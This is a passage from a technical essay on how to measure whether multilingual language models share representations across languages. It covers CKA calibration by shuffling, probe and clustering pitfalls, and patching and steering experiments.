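XGLM has the opposite problem because it has no dominant directions. The calculation keeps 1,702 of XGLM-4.5B's 2,048 dimensions, and small differences between languages add up across them. Suppose two languages have round clusters of equal size whose centres are *δ* standard deviations apart in each of *k* dimensions. The share of tokens that fit the wrong cluster better is Φ(−*δ*√*k*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *δ* is 0.1, that share is 47% in two dimensions and 2% in 1,702. *λ* would therefore indicate almost complete sharing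 in the first case and almost none in the second, even though the languages are equally close in each dimension.

*λ* is also calculated on the same tokens used to fit the clusters. In 1,702 dimensions, a covariance matrix has about 1.4 million separate entries, and 10,000 tokens are too few to estimate them well, so each cluster fits its own tokens better than it would fit new tokens from the same language. If all the languages had exactly the same normal distribution, a token's squared distance from its own cluster's centre, scaled by the cluster's fitted covariance, would average about 1,700, compared with about 2,050 for another language's cluster. That gap is many times larger than its variation from token to token, so nearly every token would fit its own cluster best, and *λ* would be close to 0 even though the languages were indistinguishable. Real vectors aren't normally distributed,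 but the calculation suggests that XGLM's 0.03 would have been low however similar its representations of different languages were.

XGLM-4.5B has a neighbour-based score of 0.44, slightly higher than BLOOM-7.1B's 0.40, and its zero-shot transfer is also much closer to BLOOM's than to OPT's. A better version of *λ* would keep the same number of components in every model and score held-out tokens. It should also include a language probe on the kept components, because overlapping clusters mean little if the language was never recoverable from them.

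The same caution applies to other clustering studies. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared a Gaussian mixture model with two methods that turn middle-layer hidden states into words, and the three methods assigned different languages to the same hidden states. The mixture model showed earlier mixing of languages and less dominance of English. Before treating that as evidence of a language-neutral space, we should check how many dimensions the clustering used and whether they still carried information about the language.

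### Whether a decodable language rules out shared meaning

Being able to decode the language from a model's representations doesn't show that the model lacks a shared space for meaning, since that criterion would rule one out in every model in the following two studies. Full-vector probes identified the language at least 96% of the time at every layer of every model that Holmström and colleagues tested, including those with the best zero-shot transfer. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found accuracies above 90% in six models at every layer after the initial embeddings, and nonlinear probes improved on this by less than a percentage point on average.

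A multilingual model also needs information about which language a text is in, so that it can continue a French text in French. Each layer computes its output only from the hidden states of the layer below, so every layer has to preserve this information, whether or not the model represents meaning the same way across languages.

Information about the language only has to survive at some of the tokens, while the probes find it at nearly all of them. But most tokens occur mainly in one language, so a probe can infer the language from any trace of the token's identity. Probes on an untrained model would probably also do well, which makes the high full-vector accuracy even less informative about sharing.

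A probe can also separate two languages when the difference between them is small. In the first section's drawing with each French dot 1 cm above its English counterpart, a probe that reads the vertical coordinate identifies the language perfectly, although the two clouds nearly coincide. A language probe can't show whether the language part interferes with reading other properties, which is what matters for sharing.

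A transfer probe can test whether two languages encode a property along the same direction, provided that one-language probes work in both. If it succeeds on uncentered vectors, the language-specific component has little effect along that direction. If it succeeds only after each language's vectors are centered, the languages are offset along that direction, and the model's later layers may or may not correct for the offset. If it fails even after centering, as with XEUS, the languages probably encode the property along different directions. Unlike the ability to decode which language a vector came from, this failure is evidence against a shared representation.

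## Choosing a baseline

A similarity score means little until we know what score the same test gives when a model's representations of different languages share nothing. Holmström and colleagues averaged CKA over all layers and all pairs of ten languages, and all 21 models in their study scored between 0.58 and 0.73. Qwen3-8B, trained on text in 119 languages and dialects, scored 0.63, while OPT-6.7B, trained almost entirely on English text, scored 0.58. Yet after training on five tasks in English only, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.67 on those tasks in other languages, and OPT-6.7B averaged 0.41.

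The small number of sentences and a few dominant directions are more likely causes of this narrow range, and a raw CKA score doesn't distinguish either of them from shared representations. Holmström and colleagues instead attribute the range to anisotropy, in particular to a direction common to all the vectors, but they centered the vectors before computing CKA, which removes a common mean.

### Six baselines

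If translations score higher than a baseline, that counts against one explanation of the score.

| Baseline | What the researcher runs | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-language pairs | An English sentence against a random French one | All vectors at this layer point in similar directions |
| Matched non-translations | An English sentence against an unrelated French one that matches the translation in length, word frequency and shared tokens | Those surface properties raise the score |
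| Unrelated sentences in the same language | An English sentence against a random English one | The model separates the languages more strongly than it separates meanings |
| Shuffled correspondences | The whole dataset, with the French sentences in random order | The number of sentences and the width of the vectors produce the score |
| Untrained network | The same test on a copy of the model with random weights | The tokenizer and architecture produce the score without any learning |
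| Mostly English model | The same test on a model with little multilingual training | Training on English, plus a little stray text in other languages, is enough |

The baselines are ordered roughly by strictness, except that shuffling is no stricter than using random pairs. Shuffling serves the same purpose for metrics such as CKA that need a whole dataset, and for an average cosine the two are practically the same calculation.

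The last two baselines are the most demanding because they keep the same sentences and change the model. The second model therefore receives every cue in the data, including those a researcher would not have thought to control for when matching sentences.

An untrained network can score above chance when sentences and their translations share names and numbers, because random layers preserve some of the differences between their inputs. Shuffling the translation pairs doesn't reveal this, because it separates the matching names along with the matching meanings.

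Gröger and colleagues compared two unrelated random networks on the same random inputs. Raw CKA rose with network width, but CKA calibrated against shuffled pairings stayed at zero. They conclude that sharing inputs produces no real similarity, but that can't be true in general. If each network is a random linear map from *p* input coordinates to *d* output coordinates, CKA approaches about *d*/(*p* + *d*) as the number of samples grows, which is close to 1 when *d* is much larger than *p*. An untrained baseline is therefore still useful after calibration.

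A mostly English model can still share representations across languages. OPT's training data included some web text in other languages. After training on English examples, OPT-6.7B identified the topic of non-English sentences with 65% accuracy, compared with about 14% for guessing among the seven topics. Such a baseline therefore reflects the sharing a model picks up incidentally, and a multilingual model that barely beats it may still share a good deal.

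Both baselines can also differ from the model under test in how anisotropic their vectors are, and a second trained model usually has a different tokenizer and width. Calibrated or rank-based scores are therefore safer to compare across models than raw scores.

### Paraphrases as an upper reference

These baselines set the bottom of the scale. A realistic top for translations is the similarity between paraphrases within one language, rather than a score of 1, because even two English sentences with the same meaning rarely have identical vectors.

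In the earlier cosine example with a language offset, an English sentence scored 0.77 with its French translation, 0.73 with an unrelated French sentence and 0.91 with an unrelated English one. An English paraphrase as close in content to the original as the translation is would score 0.95.

For a claim about shared content, we can compare how much having the same meaning raises the score between languages and within English. It adds 0.045 in both cases (from 0.727 to 0.773 between languages, and from 0.909 to 0.955 within English), so by this comparison the model represents content as consistently across languages as within one. For a claim about shared position, we can measure both the translation and the paraphrase from 0.727. The translation then covers only a fifth of the distance to the paraphrase, because the offset between the languages lowers its score.

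Paraphrases usually share more tokens with the original than translations do, which can inflate the upper reference. Writers should therefore replace as many content words as they can and keep the length similar. Paraphrases that change only a word or two would make almost any translation look poor.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that turns any similarity metric into a score with a meaningful zero. Let *X* hold the English vectors and *Y* the French ones, with one sentence per row, and let *s*_obs be the score for the correct pairing. The researcher puts the rows of *Y* in a random order *π*, recomputes the score, and repeats this *K* times:

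$$s^{(k)}=s\big(X,\pi_k(Y)\big),\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

The next step is to sort all *K* + 1 scores, including the real one, from lowest to highest and pick out a critical value. For a significance level *α*, usually 0.05, this is

$$\tau=s_{(\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil)}$$

where the subscript gives the position in the sorted list. With 199 shuffles there are 200 scores, and the critical value is the 190th. The calibrated score is then

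$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\;0\right)$$

where *s*_max is the metric's maximum, which is 1 for CKA. A real score at or below the critical value becomes 0, and perfect similarity stays at 1. Park and colleagues' normalized cosine has the same form, with the average random score in place of *τ*.

Suppose the real CKA is 0.85 and the 190th score is 0.80. The calibrated score is (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25. The procedure also gives a *p*-value:

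$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k:\;s^{(k)}\ge s_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{K+1}$$

If none of the 199 shuffled scores reaches 0.85, *p* is 1/200, or 0.005. With 199 shuffles, *p* can't be lower than this, however similar the two sets are, so a low *p*-value doesn't measure how much they share.

Calibration also makes scores comparable between datasets of different sizes. Suppose the vectors have 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance, and each English coordinate has a correlation of 0.5 with the same French coordinate. With an unlimited number of sentences, CKA would be 0.25. With fewer, the chance similarity derived in the CKA section is added on top:

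| Sentences | Raw CKA | Average after shuffling | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.982 | 0.976 | 0.25 |
| 1,012 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The last column uses the average shuffled score as its zero. Using the critical value instead, which is slightly higher, would make the calibrated score slightly lower. Gröger and colleagues prove that in this setting raw CKA approaches 1 as the vectors get wider, whatever the true value.

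This is why we can learn so little about OPT and Qwen from their raw scores of 0.58 and 0.63. Both models have 4,096 coordinates, but their chance levels also depend on how evenly the variance is spread. If shuffling gave 0.50 for OPT and 0.05 for Qwen, the rescaled scores would be 0.16 and 0.61. If it gave 0.05 for OPT and 0.50 for Qwen, they would be 0.56 and 0.26, putting OPT, the mostly English model, well ahead. These chance levels are invented, but the raw scores are compatible with either pair.

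For CKA, the debiased formula corrects much the same error, and in synthetic tests the two corrections gave nearly the same results. Shuffling also works for metrics that have no debiased formula. It takes little compute, because reordering the French sentences only reorders the rows and columns of their similarity table, so the researcher computes the table once. On one old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least that many, because calibrated scores were unstable with fewer than 50 and settled between 100 and 200.

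A calibrated score of 0 means the test could not distinguish the correct pairing from a random one. With 50 sentences, the dataset may just have been too small.

### Reporting the best layer

Researchers often compute a score at every layer and report the highest. Even if no layer has shared representations, the highest of many noisy scores will usually be well above their average. Suppose each layer's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.02. The highest of 36 scores will average about 0.14. Comparing every layer of one 36-layer model with every layer of another gives 1,296 scores, and the highest will average about 0.17.

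Real layers are not independent, since each is computed from the one before, so the true inflation is smaller. Gröger and colleagues give an upper bound that doesn't assume independence. For *M* scores with mean *μ* and spread *σ*,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max]\;\le\;\mu+C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where *C* is a constant. The bound grows slowly with *M*, but it does grow, so deeper models can look more similar merely because there are more layers to choose from.

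Calibrating each layer separately doesn't correct for picking the highest score across layers. At a 5% significance level, 36 independent layers would give at least one false positive 84% of the time. In simulations using random data in place of models with 2 to 128 layers, the highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, and so did the highest of the separately calibrated scores.

The solution is to shuffle the maximum itself. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same random order to the French sentences at every layer, recomputes all the scores and keeps the highest:

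$$T^{(k)}=\max_{\ell}\;s\big(X_\ell,\pi_k(Y_\ell)\big)$$

She then applies the formulas for *τ*, the calibrated score and *p* to these maxima. Using one order for all layers preserves the correlation between them. A separate order for each layer would make the layers look independent and make the critical value too high.

The calibrated maximum can miss similarity when chance levels differ between layers. Suppose an early layer scores 0.52 with the correct pairing and about 0.50 after shuffling, while a middle layer scores 0.45 and about 0.05. The highest raw score is 0.52 and the highest shuffled score is about 0.50, so the calibrated maximum is only 0.04, although the middle layer's similarity is clearly above chance. It is better to rescale each layer by its own average shuffled score before taking the maximum, and to do the same in every shuffle. The procedure works for any summary of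 the layers, as long as the shuffled data go through the same steps as the real data.

The same applies to the choice of pooling method and prompt. A researcher who tried three pooling methods with four prompts and reported the best combination has picked from twelve times as many scores. If repeating the whole search for each shuffle takes too much compute, she can choose the layer, pooling method and prompt on half of the sentences and report the score on the other half.

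### The vision–language result

Huh and colleagues claimed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations converge, even between vision models and language models. Gröger and colleagues used their method to re-examine this claim. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 images and their captions, using the best layers for each of the 204 pairs.

Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and language model capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a similarity score based on the best-fitting rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 on a subset of the models. Even for unbiased CKA, it fell from 0.65 to −0.01, which suggests that the maximum still needs calibrating after the chance level is removed from single scores.

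Neighbourhood agreement, by contrast, had nearly the same correlation with capability before calibration (0.85) and after (0.84). This metric measures the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours and *n* items, or about 0.01 here, and doesn't depend on the models' widths.

The paper concludes that global convergence largely disappears while local agreement remains. This conclusion needs some care, because a correlation of 0.45 is still moderate and, with only 12 language models, uncertain. Also, it was the *trend* with capability that weakened, while all 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of metric, most of them with the lowest *p*-value that 500 shuffles allow.

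The agreement between neighbourhoods did not extend to distances. The team ran a version of CKA that weights only very close items and so depends on exactly how close they are. Its raw scores were near 1 but fell to about zero after calibration, and for most pairs of models the calibrated scores were indistinguishable from chance.

The experiments compared images with text and videos with text, not one language with another, and always used separately trained models. There is far more reason to expect similar representations for two languages inside one model. But a claim that larger multilingual models share more between languages has the same weakness as the original claim about images and text if it rests on raw CKA at the best layer.

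### What shuffling cannot remove

Shuffling breaks every connection between an English sentence and its translation, including those that have little to do with how the model represents meaning. After shuffling, a long sentence may be paired with a short one, a sentence about football with one on another topic, and a technical sentence with a casual one. If the real score is higher than the shuffled scores, any of these connections could be the reason.

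The model in the CKA section shared no meaning between languages but scored 0.81 purely because of sentence length. With 1,012 sentences, its critical value would be about 0.004, so the calibrated score would still be 0.81, and the *p*-value would be as low as the number of shuffles allows. Calibration would not remove the effect of sentence length, but it would make the score look more trustworthy.

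A restricted shuffle can control for some of these properties. Gröger and colleagues point out that when samples come in groups, shuffling has to preserve the grouping, for instance by reordering items only within a group. For a cross-lingual test, the researcher can sort the sentences into blocks of similar length, topic and word frequency, then shuffle within each block. In the length-only model, sentences would swap places only with others of nearly the same length, so the shuffled scores would stay close to 0.81 and the calibrated score would fall towards zero.

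The blocks shouldn't be too small. Randomly reordering a block leaves an average of one sentence paired with its own translation, whatever the block's size. That is a fifth of the sentences in blocks of five, but only 2% in blocks of fifty. These remaining pairs raise the shuffled scores and can hide real sharing.

Names and numbers usually belong to a single sentence, so no block can preserve them. Controlling for them requires the matched or edited sentences described in the section on sentence length, word frequency and shared tokens.

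Whether the baseline should hold topic constant depends on the claim. Topic is part of meaning, so a model that groups English and French football reports together does share some information across the two languages. But sharing topic is much less than representing a *sentence* in a common form, and a baseline that shuffles over the whole dataset can't distinguish the two.

### Auditing the semantic hub experiment

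The cosine similarity experiment by Wu and colleagues is a good case to examine because it is influential and its baseline is better than most. They ran 5,260 English-Chinese sentence pairs from professionally translated newswire through the 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM.

They added the words "This represents" after each English sentence and the equivalent after each Chinese one. A mainly English model tends to switch back to English after a complete Chinese sentence, which would confuse the comparison, but it is less likely to switch in the middle of a sentence. They used the hidden state at the last token as the vector for each sentence. At every layer, they computed the cosine between the two vectors of each translation pair and subtracted the average cosine of non-matching pairs. The difference was positive, and largest in the middle layers.

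Subtracting this baseline prevents the most common error, because it removes whatever a common mean adds to every score. It also removes the average effect of the template, which is the same in every input. The baseline is separate for each layer, so higher anisotropy in the middle layers can't alone explain the peak there. The experiment uses the last token, which avoids the direct effect of averaging over sentences of different lengths.

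The choice of languages helps too, because English and Chinese have different scripts and so share few tokens.

But the non-matching sentences were random, so several explanations remain:

- **Topic.** A report about interest rates will usually come up against one about something else. A model that represented only the topic of a report would produce a positive difference.
- **Length and style.** The last token's hidden state can still carry information about how long the sentence was, and about whether its vocabulary was plain or technical.
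- **The predicted next word.** The hidden state at "represents" has to help predict what follows. Two translations might be similar there because both call for a phrase like "a major setback", even if the model represents the rest of their content differently. Other templates gave similar results, which makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it if they also invited an evaluation.
- **Position relative to the same language.** All the comparisons were between English and Chinese, so the experiment tests only for weak alignment.

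Wu and colleagues used stricter controls elsewhere in the same paper. In one test, they compared English sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation for who did what to whom. Each sentence shares most of its words with its notation, so they built a baseline by swapping the names in the notation, which made Evelyn the seller but left the word overlap unchanged. The correct notation's representation was still more similar to the sentence's than the swapped version's was, although BLOOM, which had passed the translation test, did not do much better than chance.

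A test on arithmetic also controlled for wording. It compared "5+3" with its exact translation, "five plus three", and with other phrases of the same value, such as "two plus six". Similarity was higher for equal values than for different ones even when the operands differed, so matching each digit to its English word can't explain the result.

The translation experiment has no equivalent of either control. The closest would be to use a Chinese sentence with the roles reversed as the non-match, so that "The bank criticised the minister" is compared with the Chinese for "The minister criticised the bank". Retrieval uses hard negatives of this kind. An easier improvement would be to draw each non-matching sentence from the same news story, or at least to match it for subject and approximate length. If the difference in the middle layers remained, it would be good evidence that the models share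 more than topic.

The experiment supports the semantic hub inequality only for random pairs, on average. Topic probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because the Llama models did well with swapped names, but that test involved only English and a formal notation.

### When a difference of 0.02 is large

The audit leaves one more question, which is how big the difference has to be. Suppose translations score 0.02 higher on average than non-translations. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the scores vary from pair to pair. A simple effect size divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores:

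$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{translations}}-\bar{s}_{\text{non-translations}}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If both kinds of score are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a random translation outscores a random non-translation with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Standard deviation | Effect size | Translation scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4 | 99.8% of the time |
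| 0.02 | 1 | 76% |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 56% |

In the first row, the metric almost always distinguishes a translation from a random sentence, while in the last row it does little better than chance. The first row is quite plausible for a highly anisotropic model, whose scores fall in a narrow range. If random pairs average 0.99, translations can average at most 0.01 higher.

Statistical significance doesn't measure how well the scores separate translations from non-translations. With 5,260 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the average is 0.0014, so a difference of 0.02 is more than 14 standard errors from zero even though the two sets of scores overlap almost completely. Wu and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals for the average, which show how precisely they know the difference but not how well the scores separate the pairs. If the plot is clear enough, a reader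 can estimate the standard deviation for 5,260 pairs by multiplying the distance from the average to the edge of the interval by about 37.

Ranking accuracy is easier to interpret than an effect size and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For each English sentence, the researcher calculates the share of non-translations that score lower than the translation, then averages over sentences. Each comparison uses only scores for the same English sentence, so it doesn't matter if some English sentences score high with everything. Chance is 50%, and the average doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

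In a pool of 1,012 sentences, even a ranking accuracy of 99.8% leaves an average of about two wrong candidates above the translation. When ranking accuracy is that high, retrieval accuracy distinguishes between models better.

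## Checking similarity scores against transfer and interventions

A score that beats every baseline still describes only the arrangement of hidden states. Researchers connect it to the model's behavior in two ways. They test whether models with higher scores also transfer better zero-shot, or they intervene by inserting a hidden state from an English text into the model's processing of a French one and observing the output. Transfer tests use realistic tasks but give only correlations, while interventions show cause and effect, usually on a much narrower task.

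Holmström and colleagues ran the transfer check on four scores: CKA, the cluster-based *λ*, and two that still need a definition.

### Neuron-wise correlation and local overlap

Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) compares each coordinate with itself across two languages. Let *X*ⱼ list the values of coordinate *j* over the English sentences and *Y*ⱼ its values over their French translations. If *r* is the ordinary correlation coefficient, then for *d* coordinates

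$$\mathrm{ANC}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big|\,r(X_j,Y_j)\,\big|$$

Del and Fishel proposed ANC because both languages pass through the same model, so their coordinates already correspond, and CKA ignores this correspondence. Shifting or rescaling a coordinate doesn't change its correlation, so neither an offset between the languages nor a rogue dimension can dominate ANC. But a rotation can change ANC completely. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance swap places between English and French, CKA is 1 and ANC is 0.

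Randomly paired sentences give an ANC of about √(2/(π*n*)) for *n* pairs. With 1,012 pairs this is 0.025, far below the chance level that raw CKA can reach. But sentence length and shared names can still raise the score, and OPT-6.7B reaches 0.35 with very little multilingual training.

Taking the absolute value is also questionable, because a coordinate that is high for English sentences about sport and low for French ones can then count as perfect agreement. Holmström and colleagues call such sign flips immaterial to a neuron's function, which is reasonable when the neurons belong to separate networks. But within one model, the next layer applies the same weights to both languages, so a flip would reverse the coordinate's effect.

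Interlingual local overlap (ILO), which Wilie and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the neighbour-based score from the section on probing. The calculation pools 10,000 token vectors from each of ten languages and finds every token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. For each language *a*, it then needs two numbers:

- the bridge score *B*ₐ, which is the share of the language's tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages
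- the reachability score *R*ₐ, which is the share of the nine other languages that appear among the neighbours of at least one of its tokens

The language's overlap is the harmonic mean of the two, and the layer's score is the average over languages:

$$\mathrm{ILO}_a=\frac{2B_aR_a}{B_a+R_a}$$

If 40% of French tokens have such mixed neighbourhoods and each of the nine other languages appears in at least one of them, French scores 0.57. A single token is enough to make a language reachable, so with 10,000 tokens *R* should usually be close to 1, and the score then depends mainly on *B*. If *R* is close to 1, Qwen3-8B's score of 0.63 means that about 46% of its tokens have mixed neighbourhoods, and OPT-6.7B's 0.15 means about 8%.

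ILO measures whether languages occupy the same region, but not whether a token's neighbours share its meaning. The five neighbours can include tokens of the same language, and all five could be commas. If every token's neighbours were drawn at random from the ten languages, about 93% of tokens would have neighbours from at least three other languages, and the score would be 0.96. A layer that had lost all information about both language and meaning would therefore score close to the maximum.

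### The comparison of 21 models

Holmström and colleagues tested 21 base models (models without instruction tuning), ranging from 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They used five models each from the BLOOM, OPT, XGLM and Qwen3 families, plus SmolLM3-3B. They computed similarity scores on FLORES text in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Then they trained each model on English examples of five tasks: reading comprehension, inference between sentences, commonsense questions, topic classification and finding answers in a passage. A model's transfer score is its performance in the other languages, averaged within each task and then across the five tasks. Transfer scores range from about 0.28 for OPT-125M to 0.68 for Qwen3-14B.

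The correlations are rank correlations, so they measure only whether a score puts the models in the same order as transfer does.

| Score | All 21 models | Holding size fixed | Tasks with a significant correlation | Shuffling within families | Without OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local overlap (ILO) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | *p* = 0.014 | 0.78 |
| Neuron-wise correlation (ANC) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | *p* = 0.40 | 0.64 |
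| Cluster-based score (*λ*) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | *p* = 0.056 | 0.66 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | *p* = 0.93 | 0.11 |

The size control removes the part of both the similarity score and transfer that parameter count predicts. The family control shuffles transfer scores within each model family 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one. Only local overlap passes every control. The four scores keep the same order whether each is taken from its best layer or averaged over layers.

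CKA's poor result is for raw scores, whose chance level differs between models. That should matter less within a single model, and CKA did better there. In 18 of the 21 models, languages with a higher CKA to English also had better transfer, with a median correlation of 0.47. A calibrated CKA might well have predicted transfer between models better than raw CKA's 0.14.

### How much the correlation of 0.90 establishes

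The size control and the family control each work alone, but no published test combines them. This matters because local overlap rises with every step in size within BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, so ranking the models in each family by overlap or by parameter count gives the same order. That order correlates with transfer at 0.90, 1.00 and 1.00 respectively. The two rankings differ only in XGLM, where the largest of the five models has the best transfer but the lowest overlap. Correlations with transfer in XGLM, calculated from the published results, are 0.90 for parameter count and −0.10 for overlap. Within these families, size therefore predicts transfer at least as well as local overlap does.

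The XGLM exception may arise partly because the largest model's overlap before training on the tasks was a poor guide to its overlap afterwards. Training raised the overlap by 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the task, while the median change across all models and tasks was 0.021.

Comparing languages within one model is more convincing because model size and family are constant. Local overlap correlated positively with transfer in 20 of the 21 models (median 0.68). Neuron-wise correlation with English also correlated positively with transfer in 20 models (median 0.77), so local overlap is not clearly the better score here. The amount of training text in each language could still explain both results, because more text probably improves both sharing and task performance. This is hard to check because detailed proportions by language have been published for only one of the five families, BLOOM.

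The transfer score is accuracy in other languages, so a model that is better at the task overall gets a higher score even if it loses just as much accuracy when the language changes. The results for XNLI, the inference task, allow a rough check. Across all 21 models, local overlap correlates at 0.88 with accuracy in other languages and at 0.79 with a smaller drop from English accuracy. Without the OPT models, these correlations fall to 0.72 and 0.52. Overlap therefore predicts something about transfer itself, but a good part of the relation among truly multilingual models seems to come from general ability.

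According to the study's appendix, the team chose the learning rate for each model and task by average accuracy in the target languages. A developer without test data in those languages couldn't do that and would likely get somewhat lower transfer. The ranking of models would probably change less.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because models in a family have the same architecture, tokenizer and training data. Holmström and colleagues estimate that comparisons between families effectively have closer to five independent cases. All ten languages are also fairly well represented in training data, so a developer who used the result to predict whether refusals learned in English carry over to Swahili would be applying it well outside the range anyone has tested.

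Finally, local overlap resembles the transfer it is used to predict. After English-only training, a classifier is likely to label a French text correctly if its hidden state lies among those of similar English texts, and local overlap measures how often languages mix in this way. The paper replies that the same objection applies to *λ*, which predicted transfer poorly. But *λ* failed because its calculation discarded most of the relevant dimensions, so its failure doesn't show that the resemblance is harmless. The resemblance is an advantage if the only goal is to predict transfer, but anyone who wants evidence that the model's own later layers treat languages alike has reason to look at interventions.

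### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a hidden state from another run. Suppose a French prompt states that the cat is sleeping on the sofa and asks where it is, with the options A ("on the sofa") and B ("in the garden"). The model answers B, although it answers A when the same prompt is in English. The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Run the English prompt and save the last token's hidden state at, say, layer 15.
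2. Run the French prompt, and at layer 15 replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether A is now more probable than B.

If the answer changes to A, the later layers could use an English vector in a French prompt. But the vector may have contained only "the answer is A", so the control is a patch from an unrelated English prompt whose correct answer is also A. If matching patches corrected 60 of 100 French mistakes and unrelated ones corrected 45, only the 15 extra corrections would be evidence that content beyond the answer had carried over.

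Ravisankar and colleagues, who introduced DALI, used this design on Llama 3.1 8B in the languages it officially supports. They tested it on Belebele (900 four-option reading-comprehension questions per language), XStoryCloze (1,511 stories) and XCOPA (500 two-option commonsense questions). They patched only items the model got right in English and wrong in the other language, one layer at a time, at the last or second-last token. Matching English vectors consistently corrected more answers than unrelated vectors with the same answer letter, and the effect was concentrated in certain middle layers. So the hidden states in those layers contain usable information about the question as well as the answer letter.

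The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that poor alignment with English causes the failures. Each English vector comes from a run that has already processed the question successfully, so patching it in could fix a mistake with any cause, including a French word that the model misinterpreted. A patch from a French paraphrase that the model answers correctly would be a useful comparison. If it worked equally well, distance from English would not be the problem.

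The answer format is another weakness, because the options are labelled A and B in every language. A model with separate English and French weights in its later layers could process the inserted vector with the English weights and still produce the right letter. An experiment that requires the answer in the other language is harder to pass this way.

### Moving a concept between languages

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *When Meanings Meet*, using a method from Dumas and colleagues (2025). The model receives five example translations and then has to translate one more word, for instance the Estonian "seelik" ("skirt") into French. The researchers average hidden states from prompts that translate the word for "mill" between other languages, such as Polish to Russian, and insert this average at the last token of "seelik", at layer 10 and every later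 layer. If the model now produces "moulin", French for "mill", the patch has changed the concept without changing the output language.

The averaging makes this a test of a common representation. In the main condition, the source languages exclude English and both languages of the translation being patched. With English as the output language, that leaves seven languages and 42 ordered pairs. Averaging would preserve a component common to all seven at full strength, but if each language stored "mill" in its own directions, only a seventh of each language's signal would remain.

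The study applied this to 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a mainly European-language model trained on 4 trillion tokens. It used 256 pairs of concepts, all nouns, with English, Russian and Chinese as output languages, and counted an output as correct if it matched the expected word. For most language pairs, even early in training, the patched model produced the inserted concept at least as often as the unpatched model translated it correctly from the same input language.

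Körner and colleagues compared the averaged vectors with vectors from a prompt that copied English words. The English vectors initially worked best when the output was English. For Chinese and Russian output, the averaged vectors did as well or better, even though they came entirely from other languages. This is hard to reconcile with a model that has to go through a specifically English representation.

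Patching sometimes beat ordinary translation, but native speakers' labels of the outputs showed that some of the gains came from the model choosing a different sense of a word or no longer copying the source word. Those gains aren't evidence of closer alignment, or that the shared representation is better than the one the model normally uses. For example, the French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model chose "avocado", while the patched model gave the expected "attorney", because an average over many languages keeps only the sense they have in common. The unpatched model also copied the French "tour" into English, where the patched one correctly wrote "tower".

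The labels also showed that, across all settings, outputs were more often partly right, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor", than completely wrong. A strict count of correct words therefore understates how much of the concept carried over. The method was less reliable for rare words. For the rarest ones, patched translation from French or Spanish into English was worse than ordinary translation.

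Accuracy on ordinary translation rose in the last tenth of training, particularly for less common languages. The paper suggests this happened because parallel text in many languages replaced text aligned mainly with English. But the share of high-quality text rose from 9% to 34.4% at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The patch replaces the hidden states of the input word, so the result depends mostly on the source languages and the output language, and gives little information about whether Estonian input reaches the shared representation by itself. In a smaller test with English output, the method also worked on OLMo-2 7B, a model trained on English text that probably contained some other languages by accident. In OLMo-2, vectors from English copying generally did better than the averaged ones, unlike in EuroLLM.

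### Steering with English vectors

To test the semantic hub hypothesis, Wu and colleagues added vectors to hidden states instead of replacing them. They computed a direction from English words with opposite sentiment and added it in the middle of the network while the model continued Spanish or Chinese text. The sentiment of the continuation shifted as intended. Based on this and similar interventions on other kinds of input, they argue that the model uses the shared space, and that the space is not just a by-product of training.

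The output was in Spanish or Chinese, so the problem of a common answer letter doesn't arise. But steering tests a shared direction and is nearly blind to position. Suppose each French vector is an English vector *h* plus an offset *a*, and the later layers read sentiment along *w*. Adding a steering vector *v* gives

$$w\cdot(h+a+v)=w\cdot(h+a)+w\cdot v$$

The change is *w*·*v* however large the offset is. Replacing the whole hidden state would also remove the offset, so that replacement could fail even in a model where steering works perfectly. Sentiment is also a very broad property, so a model could have one direction for it in all languages and still represent most of a sentence's content separately for each language.

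### When CKA rises and the model stays the same

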